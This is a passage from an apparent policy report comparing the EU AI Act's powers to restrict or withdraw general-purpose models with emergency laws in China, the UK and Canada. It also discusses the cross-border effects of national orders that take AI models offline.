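The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, require its provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale or use in the EU, or have the provider withdraw it. These measures are formally requests under the act, but a provider that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

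Under the act, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern." For restricting or withdrawing a model, the act requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate." The more drastic measure therefore has the looser written test, though EU courts would also expect it to be proportionate.

Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. This resembles the technical finding proposed for the United States, except that the Commission can act without an alert and does not have to act on one. The law sets no end date for a restriction on a model.

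Developers can show that they comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice. Zhang and colleagues point out that this includes defining at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimating when their models might reach it. Officials could use those estimates to decide when to have tests and response plans ready.

The act mostly does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the main model in the July break-in might have been outside the Commission's reach. It might also be out of reach under the American AI Kill Switch Act. The EU's definition of a serious incident mostly requires harm, so it would not have helped either.

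| | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Emergency Response Law | A sudden event that causes or may cause serious social harm | The level of government that matches the severity | None fixed; officials must lift measures when the danger passes | Mainly higher levels of government |
| UK, Civil Contingencies Act | Serious damage that has occurred or is about to, with an urgent need for new rules | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if time is short | 30 days, renewable | Both Houses within seven days; courts |
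| Canada, Emergencies Act | An urgent, temporary crisis that no other law can handle | Cabinet, on reasonable grounds | 30 days for public order, 90 for public welfare, renewable | Both Houses, courts and a compulsory inquiry |
| EU, AI Act | A breach of the rules or a systemic risk | The Commission | None | EU courts |

The European power is the closest of the four to an emergency order, since it applies to one model and doesn't make unrelated powers available. But Britain and Canada have much better rules for ending an emergency. A country that copied the EU's approach could add an expiry date and Canada's compulsory inquiry without slowing the first decision.

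### When one country's order removes a service everywhere

The American order of June 12 took both of Anthropic's models offline worldwide, although it covered only foreign nationals' access. According to Hansard, science committee chair Chi Onwurah cited the order four days later, in the Commons debate on the cyber bill, as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on foreign technology. A British company using Fable 5 to find flaws in its own software would have lost access to it that evening with no British official involved.

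National officials may also misjudge the cost of such an order. In the earlier example, a $5 billion measure that saved $500 billion if the threat was real had an alarm level of 1%. If $3 billion of that cost fell abroad and officials ignored it, the alarm level would appear to be only 0.4%. Ignoring the harm prevented abroad would raise the figure instead. The two errors cancel out only if the share of the cost that falls abroad equals the share of the harm prevented there.

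An order can also fail to stop attacks from abroad. If a developer blocks only European users to comply with a Commission order, an attacker elsewhere can still use the model against a European target.

Governments therefore have good reason to warn each other of an AI emergency, but they have no agreed procedure for doing so. The criteria from Gomez and colleagues could help decide when an incident needs other countries' help, but no organization is responsible for receiving alerts and passing them on, as the World Health Organization is for outbreaks. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends preparing a procedure before a crisis. It suggests that the UN's digital technology office write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, and that leaders set up emergency back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It also says the international network of AI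 safety institutes could host rapid-response teams, probably starting with allied countries that already share intelligence.

Starting with allies is realistic but leaves large gaps. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the British government wants to limit international information sharing under the cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, whose other members are the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would exclude China, Japan and India. An attack using a widely available model could hit any of them, so Britain would need another channel for urgent warnings.

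Without waiting for a treaty, the government issuing an order could state which users abroad will lose access and let approved foreign hospitals and power companies keep a restricted version. It could also give partner governments a few hours' confidential notice so that essential services could switch to another model. Longer notice makes a leak more likely, so officials might have to shorten or skip it when they are trying to stop a theft of model weights.
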